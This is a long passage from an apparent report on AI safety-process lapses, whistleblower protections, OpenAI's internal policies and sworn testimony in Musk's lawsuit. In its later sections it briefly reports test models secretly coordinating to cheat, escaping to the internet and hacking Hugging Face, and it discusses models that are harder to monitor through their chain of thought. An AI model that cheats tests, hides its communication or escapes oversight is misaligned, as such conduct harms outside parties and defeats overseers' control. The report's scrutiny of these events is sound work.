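The fourth principle is the most contentious. Nearly everything an employee might reveal about a skipped test is confidential, so a right to speak that excludes confidential information would be of little use. But a company could reasonably worry that anyone who lost an internal argument would decide that the process had "failed" and go to the press. To limit this risk, the signatories agreed that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one existed. Even so, the principle would probably not have protected Aschenbrenner, who shared his document to get comments on it.

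An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that the company also pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its new safety committee. Platformer found the group's specific charges thin but said the signatories' agreements with their employers might have prevented them from saying more.

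### Why whistleblower law did not clearly help

The letter's signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, and many AI risks were not yet regulated. Most of the lapses described so far involved voluntary commitments, such as the rule that Microsoft broke in India, the Preparedness Framework and the compute pledge. In 2024, an employee who reported a breach of one of these commitments could not easily point to a law that had been broken, and so could not be confident of protection against retaliation.

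There were possible ways round this. If a company had misled investors about its safety work, for example, a report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) might have qualified for protection under securities law. But the employee would have had to go to the SEC and show a plausible link between a missed safety test and a securities violation. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty* that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation does not cover people who report only inside their company. An employee who took a concern to OpenAI's directors, as Aschenbrenner did, would therefore not have had that protection even if the concern involved securities fraud. Legislators have since passed laws that cover some reports about AI safety.

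One or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC and, on 1 July 2024, wrote to its chair, Gary Gensler, asking the agency to investigate OpenAI's agreements with employees, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. An SEC rule forbids companies to impede people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for such reports, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and had to give up the rewards the law offers whistleblowers. They asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024).

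The complaint to the SEC was clever because the whistleblowers did not have to prove that any safety test had gone wrong. They needed only the text of the contracts, which they gave to the agency. They also argued that OpenAI's changes in May should not end the matter, since the SEC had punished another company, KBR, over a similar clause even though KBR had agreed to fix it. A successful complaint would have protected people who reported to the SEC, but done little for someone who wanted to tell the public about a skipped review.

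Senator Chuck Grassley took up the complaint and asked Altman for the revised agreements, the number of times since 2023 that employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had allowed it (Grassley, 2024). His staff had requested records twice in July without receiving them, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to approach any government agency, and that it had voided the non-disparagement terms in May. That describes the policy after the change, whereas an answer to Grassley's question about past requests would have shown how the old agreements worked in practice.

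### William Saunders's testimony

On 17 September 2024, William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years and signed the Right to Warn letter, testified before a Senate subcommittee. He stated in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) that for long periods OpenAI had vulnerabilities that would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" bypass access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

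If Saunders is right, these vulnerabilities were more serious than the one the forum hacker exploited. The hacker read about OpenAI's technology but did not reach the models, whereas a thief who copied GPT-4 could have run it without OpenAI's safeguards. Saunders did not claim that anyone had stolen a model.

Saunders had used the systems he described, but he gave no dates or technical details. Some vagueness was sensible, since a precise description might have helped a thief, but outsiders cannot check how long the problem lasted or whether OpenAI's managers knew. The dates also affect whether this was a lapse, because OpenAI and other companies promised the White House in July 2023 that they would invest in safeguards against insider threats. The same weakness would be harder to excuse after that promise.

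Saunders also testified that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" in its testing for dangerous capabilities. He asked Congress for legal protection for whistleblowers and a clear point of contact in government. In 2024, even an employee willing to risk speaking out would have struggled to know which agency to tell that an AI company had skipped its own safety review.

### The hotline and the policy on raising concerns

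OpenAI opened its hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024, the month before the exit agreements became public. Employees can use it anonymously at any hour. In a July letter from Senator Schatz's office, the five senators who had asked about the compute pledge also asked whom OpenAI's whistleblower channels reported to. In August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked about the Integrity Line, according to the law firm Orrick (2024).

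That October, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its internal whistleblowing policy. The policy prohibited retaliation and treated violations of company AI safety policies as misconduct, which staff would investigate (OpenAI, 2024). But it put concerns about "business or policy" choices, including product launches, in a separate category and referred them to the teams responsible for those choices.

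Under this distinction, an employee could have reported the India test as misconduct, at least if the Deployment Safety Board's approval counted as company policy. But the single week of tests for GPT-4o broke no written rule, so a complaint about it would probably have gone back to the people who had set the schedule.

OpenAI revised the policy in January 2026, adding a category for "AI Safety Concerns", which includes failures to follow the Preparedness Framework and gaps in launch processes (OpenAI, 2026). The compliance team reviews these concerns with experts and may pass them to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. It may also conclude that the right people have already made a proper business decision. OpenAI does not consider this review a formal investigation, which it reserves for misconduct. Misconduct now covers breaches of the law but only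 "intentional" violations of its AI safety policies. A team that forgot to seek approval for a launch might therefore never face a formal investigation.

The table compares OpenAI's position after this revision with the four principles in the Right to Warn letter.

| Principle | OpenAI's position in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| No penalties for criticism about risks | OpenAI has dropped its standard non-disparagement terms, except where they were mutual. It has promised not to cancel vested equity. |
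| Anonymous reporting to the board, regulators and an independent body | OpenAI's compliance team runs the anonymous line and can pass concerns to the board. Staff may go to regulators without telling the company. The policy provides no independent body. |
| Freedom to raise concerns publicly | The policy protects reports to government bodies, including Congress. It mentions public disclosure only in an appendix on European law, which allows it in limited circumstances. |
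| No retaliation for sharing confidential information after other processes fail | OpenAI still forbids staff to reveal trade secrets, apart from disclosures that the law protects. |

OpenAI has largely accepted the first principle and parts of the second, but it still controls what staff may tell the public. It has a reasonable case for some of this control because its secrets are valuable to competitors and foreign governments.

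The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI company insiders, called the 2026 policy the most comprehensive that any frontier developer had published. It found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of its thirteen recommendations, though OpenAI told the group that it had begun the revision before receiving them. But AIWI doubted that employees could enforce the promise of no retaliation in court beyond what the law already guaranteed, and noted that the policy gives them no way to appeal. It cited research finding that people who reported internally account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure may partly reflect how many people try internal channels first, and it does not measure an individual's risk of retaliation.

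AIWI also found no commitment in the policy to report regularly on how many concerns staff raise or what happens to those concerns. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether a hotline receives few reports because employees have few concerns or because they do not trust it.

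## What witnesses said under oath about GPT-4 Turbo, 2025 to 2026

In 2023, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4. Sam Altman reportedly told Mira Murati that the legal department had decided the model did not need to go to the Deployment Safety Board. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and got a different answer. She then made sure the safety board reviewed the model. The best evidence about this episode comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which several of the people involved testified under oath.

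### How the lawsuit brought out evidence

Musk sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI, Altman, Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He wanted $150 billion in damages for OpenAI's charitable arm, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). He also asked the court to undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business and to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts.

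OpenAI regarded the suit as an attack by a competitor, since Musk owns xAI. In its formal answer, OpenAI (2025) wrote that Musk had left after the other founders refused to give him control or to merge OpenAI into Tesla. It added that he had paid far less than the $1 billion he had pledged.

Safety reviews came into Musk's case because of Altman's dismissal, although Musk's legal claims did not depend on them. During one deposition, an OpenAI lawyer said that a magistrate judge had ruled the events of November 2023 relevant. Musk's lawyers could therefore ask directors and executives why they had stopped trusting Altman, and some of the answers concerned the Deployment Safety Board.

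Before trial in an American civil case, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses, including people who work for neither side. Journalists have no such power, and OpenAI's own investigation had left little written record. People involved in the WilmerHale review of Altman's dismissal told The New Yorker that the firm never wrote a report and gave its findings orally to two new directors. One of them, Bret Taylor, told the magazine that the oral briefing had made a formal written report unnecessary.

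Courts prefer to hear facts from witnesses, whom the other side can question. This helps explain why the judge refused the brief from twelve former employees.

### Murati's account

On 6 May 2026, jurors watched a recording of Murati's deposition. Peters (2026) describes the exchange about the safety board in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. A lawyer asked Murati whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth about the legal department's decision, and she answered "No." She testified that she had checked with Kwon and that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the safety board.

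Peters does not name the model. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies it as GPT-4 Turbo, relying on The New Yorker. This is almost certainly right, because a lawyer used that name in 2025 when she asked Ilya Sutskever about the same dispute.

Murati knew first-hand what Altman and Kwon had each told her, but she could not know what Altman believed when he spoke. Her "No" shows that she thought his statement was untrue, though he could have been mistaken.

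It is also unclear whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review. If it fell below the safety board's unpublished capability threshold, Altman was right that it didn't need one, even if he was wrong about the legal advice. Murati's caution suggests she was not certain either.

If the review was mandatory and took place before the release, nobody skipped it, but Altman would still have misreported a step in the process, as he reportedly had with the enhancements to GPT-4. That would be a lapse, although Murati corrected it before it affected anyone outside the company.

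### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever gave his deposition in San Francisco on 1 October 2025. He confirmed that in 2023 he had sent a 52-page memo about Altman to three directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He headed one section "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB".

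The directors had asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots. He thought the request had probably come from D'Angelo but could not remember exactly. He sent the memo using a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions about his conduct "disappear". By then Sutskever believed that the directors should dismiss Altman. The memo survived and became Exhibit 19 in the lawsuit.

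Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked Sutskever how he knew what he had written about the safety board. He said that all the screenshots in that section had come from Murati and that he had not spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. In 2023 he thought he knew Altman's position, but he told Eddy, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it."

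Eddy asked him whether he had since learned facts that changed his view. He said no, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". Elsewhere in the memo, he had also trusted Murati's claims about how Altman and Brockman had left earlier positions. He repeated them without checking with Brockman or the colleague Murati was quoting.

These answers make the memo much weaker as independent evidence, but they do not show that the section was wrong. The screenshots recorded what people had written at the time, and Murati has since given the same account under oath. Sutskever admitted he had not investigated the accusation, but he did not withdraw it.

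Sutskever called secondhand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation". The directors could have investigated by asking Kwon or by requesting the safety board's file on GPT-4 Turbo, as Toner had requested the GPT-4 approvals a year earlier. It isn't clear whether they did either. They had some reason not to, because Kwon worked for Altman and asking him might have revealed their plans. Sutskever testified that the process leading to the dismissal was rushed, and blamed the board's inexperience.

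### Kwon's and Altman's answers

Kwon's account comes mainly from one message. When Murati asked him over Slack about the review, he replied, "ugh . . . confused where sam got that impression", according to The New Yorker.

This is probably the best piece of evidence in the dispute. Kwon wrote it privately at the time, and he still works for OpenAI, so he is not a disgruntled former colleague. It strongly suggests that he had not told Altman the model could skip the review.

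But Kwon wrote that Altman had an "impression", so Altman may have made an honest mistake. He may have taken a vague remark from Kwon as permission, or he may have spoken to a different lawyer. Eddy seemed to hint at confusion over roles when she asked Sutskever whether he was sure Kwon had been general counsel at the time. Sutskever did not remember Kwon's title. Still, the heading in his memo refers to "Jason's Opinion", so Altman had probably cited Kwon by name.

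An OpenAI representative told The New Yorker that the matter was "not a big deal". That fairly describes the risk to users if the safety board reviewed the model before its release, but it is less convincing as a description of how OpenAI was run. If Murati had taken Altman at his word, as most people would with a chief executive, GPT-4 Turbo might have been released without a review, and she would have believed that the lawyers had agreed to it.

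Altman does not appear to have publicly explained what he told Murati or why. When he testified at the trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, began his cross-examination by asking, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman said he believed so. When Molo asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said he typically did but had told the occasional lie, Daily Journal reports. Molo also asked whether he knew McCauley had accused him of creating a toxic culture of lying. Altman replied that he did "not hear" her testimony, according to Futurism.

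Questions this broad can embarrass a witness but establish very little, because almost anyone would have to admit to lying occasionally. A specific question about Kwon's message would have been harder to answer in general terms.

### Whether the safety board reviewed the model

Musk's side gave a more serious account of the episode. Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Murati's testimony supports the claim that Altman made a false statement but contradicts the claim that he released the model without a review, because she said she had made sure the review took place.

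Molo and Murati could both be right if the safety board reviewed the model after its release. Neither Peters nor The Mendocino Voice gives a date for the review. But Murati's account deserves more weight because she was describing something she had arranged herself, while Molo was arguing a case. A dated approval from the safety board would settle the question, but neither OpenAI nor Microsoft seems to have published one.

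According to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, McCauley testified that Altman had wrongly claimed legal clearance for GPT-4 Turbo to skip a review before "its launch in India". But Microsoft tested a different model in India, starting in 2022, well before the conversation about GPT-4 Turbo. Either McCauley or the reporter probably confused the two episodes.

On the better evidence, Murati had GPT-4 Turbo reviewed despite what Altman had told her, and the accusation against him over India is that he failed to tell the directors about the test. Combining the two stories makes Altman look worse, because in the combined version he lies about a review and the public then gets a model that nobody has reviewed.

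| Claim about GPT-4 Turbo | Best evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Altman told Murati that the legal department saw no need for a review | Murati's testimony, which Kwon's message supports | Altman's version is missing |
| Kwon had not given that advice | Kwon's message and Murati's testimony | The message is short, and another lawyer may have advised Altman |
| Altman knew that his statement was false | Murati's view that he was not truthful | He may have misunderstood Kwon |
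| OpenAI released the model without a review | Molo's contention | Murati testified that she made sure the safety board reviewed it |

The evidence is good for the first two claims and thin for the third. The fourth is probably false.

### What the directors could believe

Whatever had happened with GPT-4 Turbo, McCauley could say how the directors saw Altman. The Mendocino Voice reports her testimony that they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She listed his resistance to oversight, his lies and the concerns senior leaders had brought to the board. She also said others at the company were copying his dishonesty.

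McCauley's testimony adds little about GPT-4 Turbo. She said she had received dozens of pages of examples from Sutskever, and she probably learned of the dispute from them. Sutskever had relied on Murati. Jurors who heard about the same lie from several people could easily have thought the witnesses were independent, when everything except Kwon's message came from Murati.

Shivon Zilis, another former director, supported the complaint that Altman did not keep the board informed. She testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the launch of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times. Her account agrees with what Toner had been saying since 2024. But Zilis works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children, so her testimony needs more corroboration than most.

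Murati said that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related" and that she had wanted him to lead clearly and not undermine her. She described him as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

A list of grievances that Murati wrote in September 2022, and apparently gave to Altman, supports this description of her complaint. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes her complaints about constant panic and shifting priorities, and her request that Altman come to her directly when he was worried about something. The quoted passages do not mention safety reviews. Murati had therefore objected to Altman's way of working, for ordinary business reasons, about a year before the argument over GPT-4 Turbo.

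Musk's lawyers used her testimony to argue that OpenAI had abandoned its mission, a broader claim that she did not make. Still, the distinction between management and safety is not very useful here, because the safety board could review a model only if someone submitted it, and that depended on executives telling each other the truth about which models needed review.

Field argues that the trial exhibits mostly make Murati's own story more confusing. She had supplied much of the material in Sutskever's memo but was also the first to sign the staff letter calling for Altman's return. On the Monday after his dismissal, she texted Microsoft's Kevin Scott that they were "close to having the board resign". Toner testified that Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow".

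Murati explained that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". This is believable, since an executive can think that her boss misleads people and also that removing him overnight will wreck the company. Sutskever also changed his position, and explained in his deposition that he had expected OpenAI to be destroyed if Altman did not come back.

Murati now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, which gives her a possible motive to damage Altman, but she did not seem eager to do so when she testified. When a lawyer asked whether, by autumn 2023, she had felt that Altman was not being candid with her, she paused for a long time and answered, "not always", according to courtroom notes by the reporter Mike Isaac that appear in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026). She was inconsistent about whether Altman should keep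 his job, but that gives little reason to doubt her account of a short exchange with Kwon, especially since his message supports it.

### An expert's opinion on assumed facts

Musk's lawyers also called David Schizer, the former law dean, to testify about how nonprofit directors should behave. Schizer charged $1,500 an hour and estimated he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 from the case so far, The Mendocino Voice reports. He had never testified as an expert before.

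Molo asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review and had lied about whether it needed one. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. He testified as an expert on governance, not on whether the facts were true, so his opinion depends on Molo's assumptions. If the safety board did review the model, his answer does not apply to what happened, although he would presumably still object to a chief executive who misreported legal advice.

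Lawyers routinely question experts this way, and it is proper. But it lets a lawyer repeat a disputed allegation to the jury and have a distinguished professor condemn it, and some jurors may remember the condemnation better than the assumption behind it.

OpenAI's lawyer, Randall Jackson, challenged Schizer's expertise, pointing out that he knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer answered that he did not need to understand AI to know what directors owe a nonprofit. He was right, but Jackson's challenge did not address the larger problem with his testimony, which was that Molo had supplied the facts.

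### The value of an oath

Before the lawsuit, the public had heard about Altman's alleged dishonesty mostly from journalists' unnamed sources and from Toner. In the lawsuit, named witnesses made the accusations under penalty of perjury, and OpenAI's lawyers could test their claims. Eddy's questions to Sutskever did more to clarify the GPT-4 Turbo dispute than anything Molo is reported to have asked Altman, because she looked for and found the weak point in the memo.

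Sworn testimony is limited by what the witness knows. Sutskever could truthfully swear that he had believed Murati, but this added no new evidence about Altman's conversation with her. Witnesses also forget things, and their lawyers sometimes stop them from answering. Sutskever's lawyer told him not to say what he thought his OpenAI equity was worth when the directors dismissed Altman. The figure might have helped people judge why he changed sides, though he testified that he had not been concerned about losing the equity.

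Both sides also chose which evidence to present. The jury saw only segments of McCauley's deposition. Molo wanted examples of dishonesty and had little reason to mention that GPT-4 Turbo was reviewed. Eddy asked Sutskever how often Toner and McCauley came to the office and about Toner's links to people connected with Anthropic. Her questions may have made the directors look like amateurs with ties to a competitor, but they did not bear on whether Altman had misquoted Kwon.

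Sutskever's answers hurt both sides, which makes him more believable. He stood by his opinion that Altman had lied to people. He also said that it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for Toner to publish a paper praising Anthropic while she was an OpenAI director, and that he had once supported removing her.

A neutral investigator would have started with the safety board's records and then questioned Altman, Kwon and Murati about the same few messages. Neither side in the lawsuit had much reason to do this, because Musk's lawyers could use the accusation without the records and OpenAI's defence did not depend on what Altman had told Murati.

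### The verdict

OpenAI argued that Musk had sued too late. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took about two hours to agree, Fortune (2026) reports. They did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely.

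The jurors also did not have to decide whether Microsoft had aided the alleged breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. They did not reach OpenAI's argument that Musk's own conduct, including his attempts to hire its staff for a competing business, should count against him.

The jury had to decide whether Musk's three claims had arisen before their cut-off dates, and did not have to decide any of the safety disputes. The news site devtake gives the cut-off dates as 5 August 2021, 14 November 2021 and 5 August 2022. The first and last fall exactly three and two years before Musk filed the case on 5 August 2024. The test in India, the three enhancements and the GPT-4 Turbo dispute all came after the cut-offs, so a juror could have voted for OpenAI whether or not they believed Murati's testimony.

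The result therefore does not settle whether Altman did anything wrong over GPT-4 Turbo, and a win for Musk would not have settled it either, because even a ruling on the merits would have concerned OpenAI's duties as a charity. The jury might have treated the safety evidence as a sign that the company had drifted from its mission without deciding exactly what Altman said to Murati.

Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, saying from the bench that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding. An appeal would have to address the deadline first, so a court would return to Altman's honesty only if Musk won on that issue and got a new trial.

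## Disputes over safety process at OpenAI and other developers, 2025 to 2026

The witnesses in Musk's lawsuit described events from 2022 and 2023. In September and October 2026, several people left OpenAI and Anthropic and made newer complaints under their own names. Their accounts are less specific than the testimony, and none of them appears to have named a required test or approval that their company skipped.

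Much of the dispute stems from the break-in at Hugging Face that summer. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* gives OpenAI's account. Models taking a hacking test set up a hidden message board, used it throughout May and June to swap ideas for cheating, and eventually found a way onto the internet. Staff did not notice for weeks. Two days after they cleaned up the affected system, the models got out again. OpenAI learned of the second escape only when Hugging Face disclosed in July that unknown AI models had hacked it. OpenAI asked METR to investigate independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

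### Three dismissals at OpenAI

About a month after METR's report, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on it. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October.

OpenAI said that a "thorough investigation" had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company did not say what the information was or who had received it. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated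 Press report.

The three gave different accounts of why OpenAI fired them. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally, not in writing, that the problem was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Balesni wrote that he believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

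On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to the board's safety committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory body. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they acknowledged some conduct that OpenAI might have objected to. They wrote that Wang had permission to use the executive's account for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove her access, but it failed to do so. The executive's emails appeared among her own, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes. They also wrote that Balesni had shared materials outside the company while trying to get several developers to agree on common limits, but had removed sensitive details and checked with his managers. Korbak, by their account, had tried to follow OpenAI's policies as they stood during an unprecedented investigation.

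The main disagreement is about those policies, which OpenAI calls "clear" and the letter describes as "being developed in real time". Both descriptions could be accurate, since OpenAI has presumably had a general rule about confidential information for years, while its rules on what to tell an outside investigator may have been new. If Korbak broke the general rule while working under unfinished instructions, one might expect a warning before a dismissal.

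Someone with access could check most of this quickly. OpenAI has the text of its policies from that summer, METR has its half of the correspondence with Korbak, and Wang's requests to the IT department should have dates. OpenAI may have good reasons to say little, since employers rarely discuss dismissals in public and the three might sue, but this leaves the remaining staff to guess what their colleagues did wrong.

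The evidence of retaliation is fairly weak. Wang does not seem to have worked on the Hugging Face investigation, so retaliation over it does not easily explain all three dismissals. METR published its report before the dismissals, so dismissing Korbak could not have softened it. However, the affair resembles Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024, which also followed a dispute over what an employee could share with outside researchers.

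The letter also addresses a rumour about a leak. On 1 September The Information published an article about design changes that might make Astra, one of OpenAI's newest models, harder to monitor. Developers monitor advanced models partly by reading their "chain of thought", the text a model produces as it works through a problem. Korbak and colleagues wrote that they were not the source and did not know who was, and that the article had undermined their work on limits for models that nobody can monitor.

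The most concrete safety problem in the letter appears in a description of Korbak's job. He had helped investigate why "Astra-class models" had become harder for staff to monitor through their chain of thought. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) noted that OpenAI had acknowledged Astra would be less monitorable, and asked why the company had deployed it anyway. The reduced monitorability may well be a serious danger. But it would be a safety-process lapse only if OpenAI had promised to keep its models easy to monitor or had skipped a check before the release, and the three dismissed employees allege neither.

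The dismissed employees mostly wanted to protect the ways outsiders learn about problems. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors and to state clearly how employees may work with them. They feared that the company would use their dismissal to justify giving METR and others less access. Their fear was reasonable, since the access OpenAI gave assessors in November was narrower than Altman had promised, although OpenAI may have planned such limits before the dismissals.

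The dismissals could make lapses harder to find, even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing the employees. Korbak said a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. Employees who saw this happen to an auditor's main contact may tell the next auditor less.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson left OpenAI at about the same time, after three and a half years. He had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that the company's culture was broken.

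Robinson's old job would have put him in a good position to know if one of his reports had left out a missed test. The passages that news outlets quoted from his essay do not describe such a case. That is weak evidence that there was none, because he was writing about something else and may still have to keep some information confidential.

Robinson argued that OpenAI could follow all its rules and still be unsafe. The company releases products, looks for problems and improves its safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake cannot lead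 to disaster. He had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in aircraft or reactor safety.

In a general warning, Robinson wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes. People in a hurry are more likely to miss a step and less likely to record that they missed it. People who tested GPT-4o and o3 had complained about the pace in 2024 and 2025, mostly anonymously. Robinson's account suggests that the pace had not eased much.

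Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said the decision to speak was his alone. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had shelved the launch of a version of Astra that week after the model failed its own safety tests. This counts in OpenAI's favour, because in 2024 it was unclear whether a bad result could have stopped the launch of GPT-4o. But it only partly answers Robinson, who was worried about problems that tests do not catch.

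### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither company was acting responsibly. Bot Mutiny quotes him as saying that the companies are "gambling with our lives".

Coxon argues that the companies should not be taking the risk at all. He does not appear to have alleged that Anthropic skipped a particular evaluation, misreported a result or released a model against its own rules. Someone could agree with him and still believe that Anthropic carries out every check it has promised.

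Records of completed tests would not refute a charge like this. Anthropic's staff also share some of Coxon's worries. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Coxon and Hubinger therefore seem to disagree less about the long-term danger than about whether a responsible person can keep building these systems.

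### Why xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have produced few accounts

Few former staff of the other large developers have given comparable accounts. Former xAI employees told The Verge in early 2026 that the company had little regard for safety, but they spoke anonymously and in general terms. Two Google DeepMind researchers signed the Right to Warn letter, which Platformer found short on details, but neither seems to have described a lapse at the company since. No former Meta employee appears to have publicly described a skipped safety test on one of the company's most capable models.

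Events in 2026 give some reason to doubt that these companies have fewer lapses. Meta disclosed that it had told a model to hack a fictitious company inside a test, and that the model had instead broken into a real company whose website used the same name. Irregular, a contractor helping to run the tests, had mistakenly given the model access to the internet. Anthropic blamed the same mistake for three cases in which its models hacked outside companies. If the tests were meant to be sealed off from the internet, both developers' tests lacked a required precaution. The companies, not their staff, made these incidents public.

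The lack of detailed accounts from xAI is not very reassuring. Rosie Campbell, who testified about OpenAI's failings, still thought OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than xAI's. A company may also have few lapses because it has made few promises. For example, a developer that never agreed to seek a review board's approval breaks no promise by launching a model without it.

OpenAI's former staff have said far more than any other developer's, even though its exit terms were unusually harsh until May 2024. OpenAI's decision to release most of them from those terms may have helped. Tighter contracts might keep people quiet, as the Right to Warn signatories argued, but the companies are hard to compare because the others' exit papers are not as public as OpenAI's. Contracts also do not always prevent disclosure. In 2021 Frances Haugen took thousands of internal documents about Meta's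 social networks to journalists and regulators.

OpenAI has also had more occasions for internal information to come out. Its directors dismissed the chief executive, its Superalignment team broke up, and one of its founders sued it. Mira Murati described the GPT-4 Turbo dispute because a lawyer asked her about it under oath. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams belong to much larger companies, and no comparable lawsuit seems to have made their safety decisions public. This is probably the main reason more is known about OpenAI, and it is little guide to how careful each company is. The size of the safety team may matter too, since in a small team few people know which tests were due.

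Press interest explains less of the difference between OpenAI and its competitors. Although ChatGPT made OpenAI famous and reporters may have more contacts there, news outlets also covered Coxon's resignation and Meta's disclosure. A former Google DeepMind researcher with good evidence of a skipped test would probably have little trouble finding a reporter.

### Two disputes over OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

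Outsiders can sometimes point out a possible lapse without help from insiders if the company has published its rule and enough facts to apply it. This happened twice in 2026 with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which by then used two thresholds, "high" and "critical".

In February, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to reach the high threshold for cybersecurity. The framework attaches several protections to that rating. One is a set of safeguards for models that a company uses heavily in its own research, meant to catch a model that acts deceptively or hides what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, warned that OpenAI might have skipped these safeguards. OpenAI replied that they were required only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown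 that ability, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*

The two sides disagreed more about what the rule meant than about what OpenAI had done. OpenAI's interpretation may be right, but it was also convenient for the company, as it had been when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card.

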